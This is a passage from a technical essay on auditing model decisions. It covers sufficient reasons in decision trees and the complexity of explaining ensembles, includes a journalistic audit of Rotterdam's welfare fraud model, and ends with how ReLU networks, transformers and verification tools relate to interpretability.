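The reply describes the lender's procedure correctly, but the lender could have made all the same decisions with a different procedure. McTavish and colleagues call two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Their simplest example is a rule that requires both of two features, which two trees can test in opposite orders. Both orders are equally justified, and most training programs return one of them arbitrarily. Yet Gini importance, a standard measure of how much a tree relies on each feature, gives different results for the two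 trees. The order of tests can also matter when data is missing. If the lender has lost its record of an applicant's missed payments, its tree cannot get past the first test, even when the account is new and a refusal is certain.

Their remedy is to replace the tree with a formula that has no order. They join up the conditions of every path to one output and simplify the result. For the lender's refusals, the paths give:

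refuse if x1, or (not x1 and x2), or (not x1 and not x2 and x3)

This simplifies to "refuse if x1 or x2 or x3". McTavish and colleagues prove that equivalent trees always reduce to the same formula, and that the formula gives an answer whenever the known features determine it. Simplification can be slow for large trees, though they expect it to be quick for trees with few leaves. The shortest formula may leave out some sufficient reasons. One of their trees has three minimal sets of conditions for a positive output, but the shortest formula contains only two. A longer version, the Blake canonical form, contains all three.

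Sometimes the order of the tests matters. A hospital may do an MRI scan, or a lender may pay for a credit check, only when the tree reaches a test that needs it. An auditor who wants to know what information the organisation gathered about a person, and when, needs the actual path. But the path is a poor guide to which facts were enough to produce the result unless somebody removes the unnecessary tests.

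Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This counts against the slogan that trees are interpretable more than it counts against Rudin's case. She asks for models whose form makes them useful to people, and a reader of the lender's whole tree can see at once that any of the three conditions leads to a refusal. The redundancy results show, however, that one of her claims is too broad. She writes that explanations "must be wrong" because they cannot equal the model. That holds for a simpler model built to imitate the original on every input. But the sufficient reason {x3} is also an explanation derived afterwards, and it is exactly true even though it is much shorter than the tree. This is possible because a sufficient reason covers only the inputs that share the applicant's values on its features.

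### What the whole tree leaves out

An auditor with the lender's complete tree can find every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for any applicant. The tree still contains no information about why it tests these three features and no others. The answer lies in the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Older algorithms such as CART and C4.5 choose one test at a time, and Rudin notes that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. CORELS instead searches for the list of rules that minimises:

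share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. An auditor who knows this can at least say what each rule was for, but the finished list does not include λ.

Even with a clear goal, one tree rarely scores much better than all the others. McTavish and colleagues used the same kind of goal, error plus a penalty for size, and counted the trees that came within a small margin of the best score on four datasets. On the COMPAS data they found about 12,800 such trees, which fell to about 2,100 after they merged equivalent ones. Merging reduced about 24,000 trees to about 4,700 on data about breast tumours, and about 670 to 55 on data about shopping coupons. Any two of the remaining trees give different outputs for at least one possible input. One tree could therefore flag a person whom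 another, almost as good, would not, although the counts don't measure how many real people this affects.

With so many near ties, a small change in the data can change which tree ranks first. Suppose the lender trains on 1,000 old loans. A first test on missed payments classifies 800 of them correctly, and a first test on new accounts classifies 799. The two tests disagree about one loan, which the file lists as unpaid, as the missed-payments test predicts. If a clerk discovers that the borrower repaid and corrects the file, the scores become 799 and 800, and the algorithm starts the tree with new accounts instead. Every later test then works on different groups of borrowers, so the whole tree may change.

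The new tree might make the same decisions as the original or reverse some of them. The finished tree doesn't show how close the choice between splits was. An auditor with the training data can measure the effect by drawing many random samples of the old loans, training a tree on each, and counting how often this applicant's outcome changes. If it changes in nearly half of the trees, the refusal depends a good deal on which loans happened to be in the training data, even if the path looks clear.

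An auditor cannot tell whether a feature is a proxy by reading the tree or rerunning it. Rudin reports that age and criminal history correlated with race in all of her group's datasets, so a tree that never tests race can still treat racial groups very differently. Suppose that 40 per cent of the lender's recent immigrant applicants have new accounts, against 10 per cent of its other applicants. Because the test on x3 leads to refusal for everyone with a new account, the lender refuses at least 40 per cent of the recent immigrants but may refuse as few as 10 per cent of the others. The tree would look the same if 20 per cent of each group had new accounts. Two tests that look harmless can also form a proxy together. A postcode and an age band may each contain a mixed population, while the people who match both belong mostly to one ethnic group.

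A readable tree still makes it easier to search for proxies, because the auditor knows which features to compare with outside data on ethnicity or nationality. It also shows any direct use of a protected trait, such as the test for men in the first CORELS rule. If the auditor finds that x3, the age of the account, is a proxy, they can look for a near-optimal tree that predicts repayment almost as well without testing it. If there is one, the lender would find it hard to argue that the test is necessary.

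## What is lost when many trees vote?

A lender with plenty of data might replace its single tree with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. An auditor can replay every path and read each one as easily as the path through a single tree, but no path determines the ensemble's output alone. To find which facts were enough for a refusal, the auditor has to work out how the paths combine, and no known method does this quickly for every ensemble.

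### How forests and boosted trees reach an output

Random forests and boosted trees are the common kinds of tree ensemble. To build a random forest, the training algorithm draws a random sample of the old loans, trains a tree on it, and repeats this with new samples so that the trees differ. Each tree processes a new application separately and votes for an output, such as "refuse". The forest returns the output with the most votes. The trace consists of each tree's path and vote, and the final count.

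For boosted trees, the algorithm trains one tree after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. The leaves hold numbers, and the model adds up the numbers at the leaves that the applicant reaches. If three trees give 0.8, −0.3 and 0.2, the total is 0.7, which a standard formula turns into a score between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67

The trace here contains the paths, the leaf values and their total.

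The record also has to include the rule for combining the trees. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that the popular software library scikit-learn uses the trees' probability estimates, whereas the original design for forests counts votes. Suppose two trees put the probability that a loan will go bad at 0.51 and a third puts it at 0. A forest that counts votes would refuse the loan by two to one, but a forest that averages the probabilities would accept it, because the average is only 0.34.

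### Three paths with one test each

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a forest of three trees. Each tree tests a different feature, x1 (missed payment), x2 (high debt) or x3 (new account), and votes "refuse" if that feature is 1. The majority decides, so the forest refuses a loan only if at least two of the three features are 1.

| Applicant | Votes | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive explanations |
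|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | accept, accept, refuse | accept | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| (1, 0, 1) | refuse, accept, refuse | refuse | {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x3} |
| (1, 1, 1) | refuse, refuse, refuse | refuse | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} |

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), each path consists of one necessary test and fully explains its own tree's vote. An auditor who read the paths one at a time would report three separate grounds for refusal, but none of them is enough on its own. For example, the applicant (0, 0, 1) has a new account and still gets a loan. The reason for the refusal is a pair of facts, which no single tree in the forest tests together.

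An auditor can work this out by hand for three trees, and a computer can do it for thousands, as long as each tree has only one test. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, the computer sets each remaining feature to whichever value leaves the output with the fewest votes. It can treat the features separately because no tree tests more than one. This shortcut fails once trees have two or more tests. Depending on the applicant's age, a low income might move one tree's vote away from the output and another's toward it. The computer may then have to consider combinations of values, and 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations.

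### How hard the auditor's questions become

Computer scientists sort questions into classes by how much work the answers take as the model grows.

- **Polynomial time** (at most a fixed power of the model's size) is the easiest class here.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. An example is whether a change to at most two facts would alter the output. The proof is the altered application, and the auditor checks it by running the model.
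- **coNP** contains questions for which "no" has such a proof. To show that a set of features is not a sufficient reason, the auditor needs only one input that shares the applicant's values on those features and gets a different output.
- **#P** contains counting questions, such as how many of the inputs that share those values get the same output.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP and coNP. Most researchers believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

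Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare kinds of model. They call one kind more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into an easier class. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the idea to ensembles, combining new proofs with earlier results:

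| Question about one decision | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What share of inputs with these values gets the same output? | polynomial | #P-complete |
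| What are the exact Shapley values, which divide the output among the features? | polynomial | #P-hard |

Researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. The result on Shapley values assumes independent features and concerns the model's final decision. For a boosted model's total before any cut-off, a computer can find each tree's Shapley values separately and add them up in polynomial time.

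A construction from Izza and Marques-Silva shows why sufficient reasons are hard to check in forests. The lender's original rule refuses a loan if x1, x2 or x3 is 1. A forest can follow this rule with one tree for each condition and two more trees that always vote "refuse". Refusal needs three of the five votes and two are certain, so any one condition is enough. The same method turns any list of n alternative conditions into a forest of n trees plus n − 1 constant ones, and each condition can combine several facts. An auditor who asks whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for refusal is asking whether the lender refuses everybody. With combined conditions, that is a well-known coNP-complete problem, so a quick way to check sufficient reasons in forests would solve it too.

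The problem stays hard even when the trees are small. It is still coNP-complete when each condition combines at most three facts, and a tree for such a condition needs at most three tests. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions in the table stay hard for ensembles of constant-size trees, because the number of trees can still grow.

With only a few trees, a computer can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, discard the contradictory ones (say, income below £30,000 in one tree and above £50,000 in another), and count the votes for the rest. But k trees of m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations, which grows quickly with the number of trees. If each tree has 100 leaves, three trees give up to a million combinations, five give up to ten billion, and 100 give up to 10²⁰⁰.

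"Tractable for few trees" means that for any fixed k, the time is polynomial in the size of the trees, m, but the exponent rises with k, so 20 trees may still be unmanageable. A stronger guarantee would let k affect only a multiplying factor, as in 2ᵏ × m², and leave the exponent of m fixed. Under a standard assumption, Bassan and colleagues rule this out for every question in the table, unless the number of leaves per tree has a fixed limit. Even with such a limit, they claim the stronger guarantee for only four of the questions and leave out the smallest sufficient reason, which is already NP-complete for one tree. They advise that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. Using only a few models doesn't help with linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, because combining just two of them makes the questions hard.

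Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. A computer might take only a fraction of a second to find a sufficient reason that contains 40 features, but a reason that long would be of little use to an applicant.

### What solvers manage on real forests

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a real lender's forest may be much easier to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva translate a forest into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true and rules out many combinations at a time. The formula is true when certain facts about the applicant hold but the forest gives a different output. If the solver proves that no values satisfy it, those facts are a sufficient reason. As with a single tree, the explainer tries to drop the facts one by one, but here the solver checks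 whether the remaining facts are still sufficient.

One example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70 kg. Two trees vote "yes" and one votes "no". The explainer finds that blocked arteries and chest pain are together enough to guarantee the forest's "yes". One of the "yes" paths also tests circulation, but if circulation had been good, that tree would have tested for blocked arteries instead and still voted "yes".

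The researchers timed the explainer on 32 public datasets, with forests of 100 trees that were three to eight tests deep. On a laptop, the average time per case was under one second for all but three datasets. The slowest dataset, with 64 features and ten possible outputs, averaged 2.78 seconds per case, and its slowest case took 14.64 seconds. The explainer was faster than Anchor, a well-known program that estimates such reasons without a guarantee, on more than 96 per cent of cases.

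An auditor who holds a forest of this size can therefore expect an exact reason for a refusal within seconds, despite the coNP-completeness. This will be one minimal reason, but not always the shortest. The timings don't carry over to boosted trees, because these add up leaf values instead of counting whole votes. Whole votes can be expressed in pure logic, but adding up leaf values requires solvers that also handle arithmetic. When Izza and Marques-Silva used that kind of solver for forests, they lost the speed advantage.

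### Replacing the ensemble with one tree

Another approach is to turn the ensemble into a single model that people already know how to explain. The lender's three-vote forest is exactly equivalent to a single tree that tests x1, then x2, and tests x3 only if the first two give different results. This tree contains five tests, compared with three in the forest.

A single tree that reproduces the vote of many trees can be far larger than all of them combined. Suppose that 101 one-test trees vote on 101 different features. A majority needs 51 votes, so every path through an equivalent single tree must contain at least 51 tests before the result is certain. That tree therefore has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, more than two million billion. Bassan and colleagues state more generally that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method converts every ensemble of trees into one equivalent tree.

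Decision graphs, in which branches can rejoin, avoid some of the repetition. For the 101 voters, a graph only has to track the votes so far on each side, which takes 51 × 51 = 2,601 tests. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) reports the sizes of such graphs for forests of depth-four trees trained on public data. One forest of 100 trees shrank to a graph of 15 nodes in 0.16 seconds. Another forest of 100 trees, with only five features, became a graph of 1.4 million nodes after half an hour. Both graphs match their forests on every input, but a person could read only the small one.

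Ji and Darwiche propose circuits of "and" and "or" instead. For the lender's forest, the circuit is:

refuse if (x1 and x2) or (x3 and (x1 or x2))

On a dataset about bacteria, their method produced such circuits in 7 seconds with about 83,000 nodes, while the decision graph took 55 minutes and had 1.1 million. To read reasons off quickly, they must first convert the circuit to a more restricted form, and they have no useful bound on how long that takes. Once a program has the restricted form, it can list all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision and all the shortest ways to reverse it.

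A lender could also train a small tree to imitate the ensemble's outputs, which is fast but only approximate. Suppose the imitation of the three-vote forest is a single test on x1, which matches the forest on six of the eight possible inputs. For (0, 1, 1), the imitation accepts the applicant but the forest refuses. For (1, 0, 1), both refuse, but the imitation makes the missed payment alone look sufficient for refusal, although the forest would have accepted this applicant with an older account. The rate of agreement therefore overstates how often the imitation gives a true reason. An auditor with the original forest can catch the error by using a solver to check the proposed reason.

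If the lender uses the small tree instead of the forest, as Rudin would prefer, any mismatch between the two affects only how well the lender predicts repayment.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

Journalists have audited the internal workings of a large ensemble. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED examined a boosted-tree model that Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. From 2017 until mid-2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 recipients and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, the model had 315 input variables and 500 trees of up to nine tests each. The trace for one recipient therefore contains 500 paths and up to 4,500 test results. *rotterdam risk scores*, a working reconstruction of the model, shows one person's data passing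 through all 500 trees.

The reporters sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe, and it took them nearly two years to get the material. Rotterdam gave them the code that trained the model, the list of variables with their relative importance, performance reports, a handbook for its data scientists and eventually the trained model. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally left the data in the source code of some charts. The reporters never received the labels that recorded who had broken the rules, but no other agency gave them as much. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), outsiders often don't know even the input variables of such systems.

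The reporters learned a good deal without running the model. The list of variables included about 20 on language and others based on caseworkers' opinions of a person's appearance. According to WIRED's article, race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among them, but language can be a proxy for ethnicity. The reporters also found a script in the code for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, which the city confirmed it had not used. Age ranked first on the importance list, with nearly three times the weight of the next variable, but the list did not show whether being young raised or lowered the score.

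To find the direction and size of such effects, the reporters ran the model. They first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. They then made two copies of the whole dataset, one in which everyone was a parent and one in which nobody was, and scored both. They based the design of these tests on what they had read in the code. They found more than 130 links between variables, for example that nobody can have two children without being a parent, and changed linked variables together. Because trees use exact cut-offs, the reporters also tested exact values, such as 100 days at an address, rather than ranges that could fall on both sides of a cut-off.

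Comparing real groups gave different results from comparing copies. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7 in the real groups, but the factor was only 1.09 for parents with one child in the copies, so most of the gap came from other facts that tend to go with parenthood. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed. When the reporters changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together, the effect was much larger, and poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

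The variables also interacted, so the reporters tested combinations. In one copy they made everyone a migrant mother, and in another a single Dutch man. The migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be flagged. Nobody could have tested every combination of 315 variables, so the reporters chose which ones to test based on the earlier results and interviews with people the city had investigated.

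van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the biases before it used the model, by examining its categories against the history of Dutch welfare. The language variables support them, since a reader could suspect a proxy from the names alone. But names are a poor guide to how much a variable matters. The model had a variable for whether a person was single, which hardly affected the score, while the length of the current or last relationship did.

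These tests avoided the hard problems in Bassan and colleagues' table because they measured averages over about 13,000 people without proving anything about all possible inputs. They therefore cannot identify which facts were enough to get a particular recipient investigated. Some of the altered people were also unrealistic, such as people over 60 with young children. Without the fraud labels, the reporters could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. The model also had little basis for scoring young people, because its training data contained only 52 people under 27. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

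Lighthouse Reports also described Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. Each tree in this kind of model uses only one feature, or sometimes a pair, and the model adds up the results. An auditor can therefore plot how the score changes with each feature. For Rotterdam's model, the reporters could only estimate this by rescoring the whole dataset.

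## What does a trace of a neural network's activations show?

The activations in a neural network's trace have no labels, so an auditor can learn less from them than from a decision path. The lender's original rule shows this on the smallest possible scale, because a network can carry it out with one unit:

a = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

The activation is 1 if the applicant has no missed payment, no high debt and no new account, and the lender then accepts. In every other case the sum is zero or negative, so the activation is 0 and the lender refuses. The trace for the applicant (0, 0, 1) is a single number, 0, and it is the same for the six other combinations that lead to refusal. An auditor who also has the weights and the input can work out that the new account was enough for a refusal, but only because the formula is short.

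### One formula for each activation pattern

The function max(0, z) is known as ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It multiplies the incoming sum z by 1 if z is positive and by 0 otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU is a multiplication by a known 1 or 0, and the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. With one layer of units between input and output, the calculation is:

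f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the constants, and D holds a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying this out leaves one weight per feature and one constant. Further layers add multiplications of the same kind, so the result is still a weighted sum of the original features. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) gives the formula for any number of layers. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) states that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region with flat sides. If two applicants have the same pattern, anyone whose values lie on the line between theirs has it too.

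Take a network with two units. Here x1 and x2 are scores between 0 and 1, and a positive output means "accept":

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

| x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x2 − 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| off | on | x2 − x1 |
| off | off | 0 |

At (0.8, 0.6) the activations are 0.4 and 0.2, both units are on, and f = 0.2. The contributions of x1 cancel, leaving f = 2x2 − 1, though someone reading the trace might think x1 counts twice because both units give it a weight of 1. At (0.6, 0.8) the unit for x1 − x2 is off, so x1 doesn't cancel, and f = x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.4.

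The score x1 matters at (0.8, 0.6), even though the exact local formula, 2·x2 − 1, gives it a weight of zero. That formula holds only while both units stay on. With x2 at 0.6, the output stays at 0.2 for any x1 from 0.6 to 1, but it falls as x1 drops below 0.6 and reaches zero at 0.4, where the applicant is refused. Lowering x2 to 0.5 also leads to a refusal. Since a change to either score alone can reverse the decision, the only sufficient reason contains both.

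The size of an activation also means little by itself. A developer could multiply all the weights into a unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. The unit for x1 − x2 would then have an activation of 2 instead of 0.2 at (0.8, 0.6), but the network would give the same outputs for every input. An auditor therefore shouldn't rank units by activation size.

The local formula still shows exactly how small changes in one applicant's features affect the output, and a computer can work it out in about the time of a few runs of the network. An auditor should also check how far each feature can move before the pattern changes.

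### The equivalent decision tree

The table above is a decision tree. Its root tests whether x1 + x2 is above 1, each branch then tests whether x1 is above x2, and each of the four leaves holds a formula. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converts ReLU networks of any depth into trees the same way, with one test for each unit. Villani and McBurney give a formal proof.

In deeper networks, the results of earlier tests change the later ones. In one of Lee and Jaakkola's examples, the first test is whether x1 − x2 + 1 is at least zero. If it is not, the next test uses −4·x1 + x2 + 4. If it is, the first unit adds 4 times its activation to that expression, so the next test uses −3·x2 + 8 and no longer depends on x1.

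Such a tree can be informative when it is small. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² from examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Four units give 2⁴ = 16 leaves, but many are impossible to reach. For example, an x below −1.16 cannot also be above 0.32. Five leaves remained after Aytekin removed the impossible ones. For x above 1, the network uses 3.47x − 2.83, which gives 31.9 instead of 100 when x is 10. A reader can see this from the tree, but not from the activations for a single input.

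The tree grows quickly with the number of units. N units have 2^N conceivable patterns, and Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. That figure overstates the problem when there are few features. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three units in one layer with two features can produce only seven of their eight patterns. In general, one layer of N units with n features has at most this many patterns:

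C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. For 64 units, the limit is 2,081 patterns with two features and about 184 billion with ten.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of the branches by building only those that the training data reaches. A lender with 50,000 old loans would get at most 50,000 leaves. Extrapolating from smaller networks, the researchers estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. The tree's outputs match the network's to within rounding error, but a new applicant may have a pattern that no old loan had, and the tree then has no leaf for that applicant until somebody adds one. An auditor would want to know about such a case anyway, because the network is applying a formula that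 no training example tested. Aytekin suggests treating these inputs as invalid where the application allows it.

Villani and McBurney write that with the equivalent tree people can "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", though they acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. The length of each path is another obstacle. In a network with 10,000 hidden units and 20 features, one full path has 10,000 tests, each a weighted sum of up to 20 features. The path for one applicant can therefore contain 200,000 weights, whereas the formula at the end of it has 20 weights and a constant. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees are about as complex as the networks and that the trees' interpretability "remains theoretical" unless somebody simplifies them.

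A network can be much more compact than the equivalent tree. Lee and Jaakkola show that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share weights. Writing out the tree repeats these weights in every branch, which makes the shared structure harder to see.

### Why transformers do not fit exactly

Aytekin's claim that the equivalence holds for any network with any activation function is true for smooth functions only in a sense that has no practical use. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but a smooth curve has none, so Aytekin treats it as having infinitely many, which means that even one unit needs infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result". Most recent language models use smooth functions. Monke and colleagues point out that a developer can approximate a smooth function with straight pieces, but a close approximation needs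 many pieces, and the tree describes the approximation, not the original model.

Language models are transformers, which are built around attention, and attention causes a second difficulty. To set how much it draws on an earlier token, the model multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. Villani and McBurney show that when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, the result within one activation pattern contains products of features and is no longer a weighted sum. If the output is x1·x2, doubling both features quadruples it, which no weighted sum does throughout a region. Attention then turns the resulting scores into shares using exponentials, which are also nonlinear.

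Aytekin also applies the argument to normalisation, which rescales activations, on the grounds that it is linear after training. This is right for the kinds that use fixed scaling factors, but transformers normally divide by a number calculated from the current input, which is not a linear operation.

For a transformer, an auditor can still calculate how a tiny change in each activation would affect the output. But the resulting formula is like a tangent to a curve, which is exact at one point and grows less accurate further away, whereas the formula for a ReLU network is exact over a whole region.

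### How hard networks are to explain

For networks, the auditor's questions about sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are as hard as they are for ensembles of trees. Barceló and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with yes-or-no features, and compared them with trees and with a single weighted sum that leads to "accept" above a cut-off:

| Question about one decision | One tree | One weighted sum | ReLU network |
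|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a given output? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are hard to analyze because they can compute logical formulas. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is "not". A unit that adds n inputs, each 0 or 1, subtracts n − 1 and applies ReLU gives 1 only if all the inputs are 1, which is "and". With three inputs, (1, 1, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 and (1, 1, 0) gives 2 − 2 = 0. "Not" and "and" are enough to build every logical formula, so problems that are hard for logical formulas are also hard for networks, as they are for forests.

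The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a weighted sum than for a tree. The auditor ranks the features by how strongly each supports the output, then adds them in that order until the output is guaranteed. This doesn't work for the local formula of a ReLU network, because the formula stops applying when the other features move far enough to change the activation pattern. For example, at (0.8, 0.6), the local formula 2·x2 − 1 would make x2 alone look sufficient.

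Counting is also easier in practice than the table suggests. An auditor can fix the chosen features, draw 10,000 sets of random values for the rest and run the network on each. This estimates the share of refusals to within about one percentage point, however large the network is. Sampling fails for rare outcomes, since an outcome that occurs once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear in the sample. Barceló and colleagues show that the count for a weighted sum can be approximated quickly to within any chosen percentage of its true value, and that under standard assumptions no method can do this quickly for every network.

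Most of these results hold even for networks with only a few layers, so they do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer measure of difficulty to show that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. Their proof assumes that the weights have few digits and relies on a widely believed conjecture. It also concerns the worst case, and the researchers say that a better analysis would identify what makes particular networks hard to explain in practice.

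Excluding unrealistic applicants can make explanations harder to find, even for a decision tree. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a simple tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A sufficient reason for "0" also has to cover pictures of cats, which the auditor would like to leave out. The auditor can train a second model to recognise realistic images and ignore everything it rejects, but that model may have to be a large neural network. Explaining the tree's decisions is then at least as hard as explaining that network's, so a task that took polynomial time for the tree alone becomes NP-hard.

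### What verification tools can prove

A verification tool tries to prove that a network gives a certain output for every input in a range, whereas a cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly covers only one input. The tool usually starts by calculating how high and how low each unit's sum can go. An auditor of the two-unit network might want to know whether it accepts everyone with x1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.55 and 0.65.

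1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.55, so its unit is always on.
2. The sum x1 − x2 lies between 0.05 and 0.35, so its unit is always on too.
3. Subtracting the two ranges gives an output between −0.10 and 0.50, which leaves the question open.
4. Because both units are always on, the formula 2·x2 − 1 applies throughout. Its value lies between 0.10 and 0.30, so the network accepts everyone in the range.

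If the auditor instead fixes x2 at 0.6 and lets x1 take any value from 0 to 1, each unit can be on or off. The tool then has to split the question into up to four cases, and it finds that the network refuses an applicant with x1 = 0.3. Each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Good tools limit this growth by narrowing the ranges after each split.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a tool called Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. It could prove, for example, that an output stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. More recent tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle image networks with millions of weights. They mostly check the effects of small changes, such as whether slightly altering each pixel could change a photograph's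 label. Checking a sufficient reason is usually harder, because the features outside the set may take any value, which leaves many more units undecided. This kind of complete check is still far out of reach for large language models.

Converting a network to a decision tree can speed up verification even if nobody reads the tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, converted small networks that control simulated machines. Their method adds a test only if the inputs that reach it can fall on both sides, which avoids branches that no input can reach. Verification with the tree was up to 21 times faster for a car that has to climb out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for a cart that balances a pole. The original network can remain the controller, with the tree used only for the proofs.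 Both tasks have at most four inputs, so the speed-ups are weak evidence about a lender's network with dozens of features.

### Why single units resist labels

An auditor can prove things about a network's outputs without knowing what its units represent, but needs to know this to say "the model refused because it recognised a new account". The natural method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If the trace shows that this unit is on, the auditor doesn't know which of the three the network found.

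One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a combination of units. ("Feature" here means something that the network has learned to detect, not an item of input.) Suppose that two activations have to carry three facts, A, B and C:

- A alone gives (1, 0)
- B alone gives (−0.5, 0.87)
- C alone gives (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer checks for a fact by multiplying the two activations by that fact's pair of numbers, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the checks give 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give about 0.5 for each of them and 0 for C. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), which is also the result when none is present. The arrangement therefore works well only if the facts rarely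 occur together.

Neither activation can be interpreted on its own. A value of −0.5 for the first could mean B or C, and the second is needed to tell which. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they learned arrangements of this kind when most features were absent from most inputs. When the features often occurred together, the networks represented only the most important ones. These experiments show that superposition can produce polysemantic units, but they do not prove that it accounts for all such units in large models. Researchers have since moved from labelling individual units to searching for combinations of units that represent features.

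### Selecting a critical pathway

Another way to shorten the trace is to keep only the units that mattered for the output. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), Wang and colleagues did this for image networks. They attached an adjustable gate to each channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For one image at a time, they closed as many gates as they could while keeping the network's prediction close to the original. The channels that stayed open form the critical pathway. In one test of the pathways' usefulness, they trained a classifier to recognise adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network) from their pathways alone.

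That test shows that the pathways contain information about the image. It doesn't show that the original prediction depended on them. A pathway can reproduce an output by a route that the network did not use, as a small example makes clear:

- A = ReLU(x1) and B = ReLU(x2)
- C = ReLU(A) and D = ReLU(B − A)
- output = C + D

When both scores are positive, this network returns the larger one. If both are 1, then A, B and C are 1 and D is 0, so the whole output comes through A and C. If the auditor switches A off, C falls to 0, but D rises to 1 and the output is still 1. A search for a small set of units that preserves the output could therefore return B and D, even though D was 0 in the original run.

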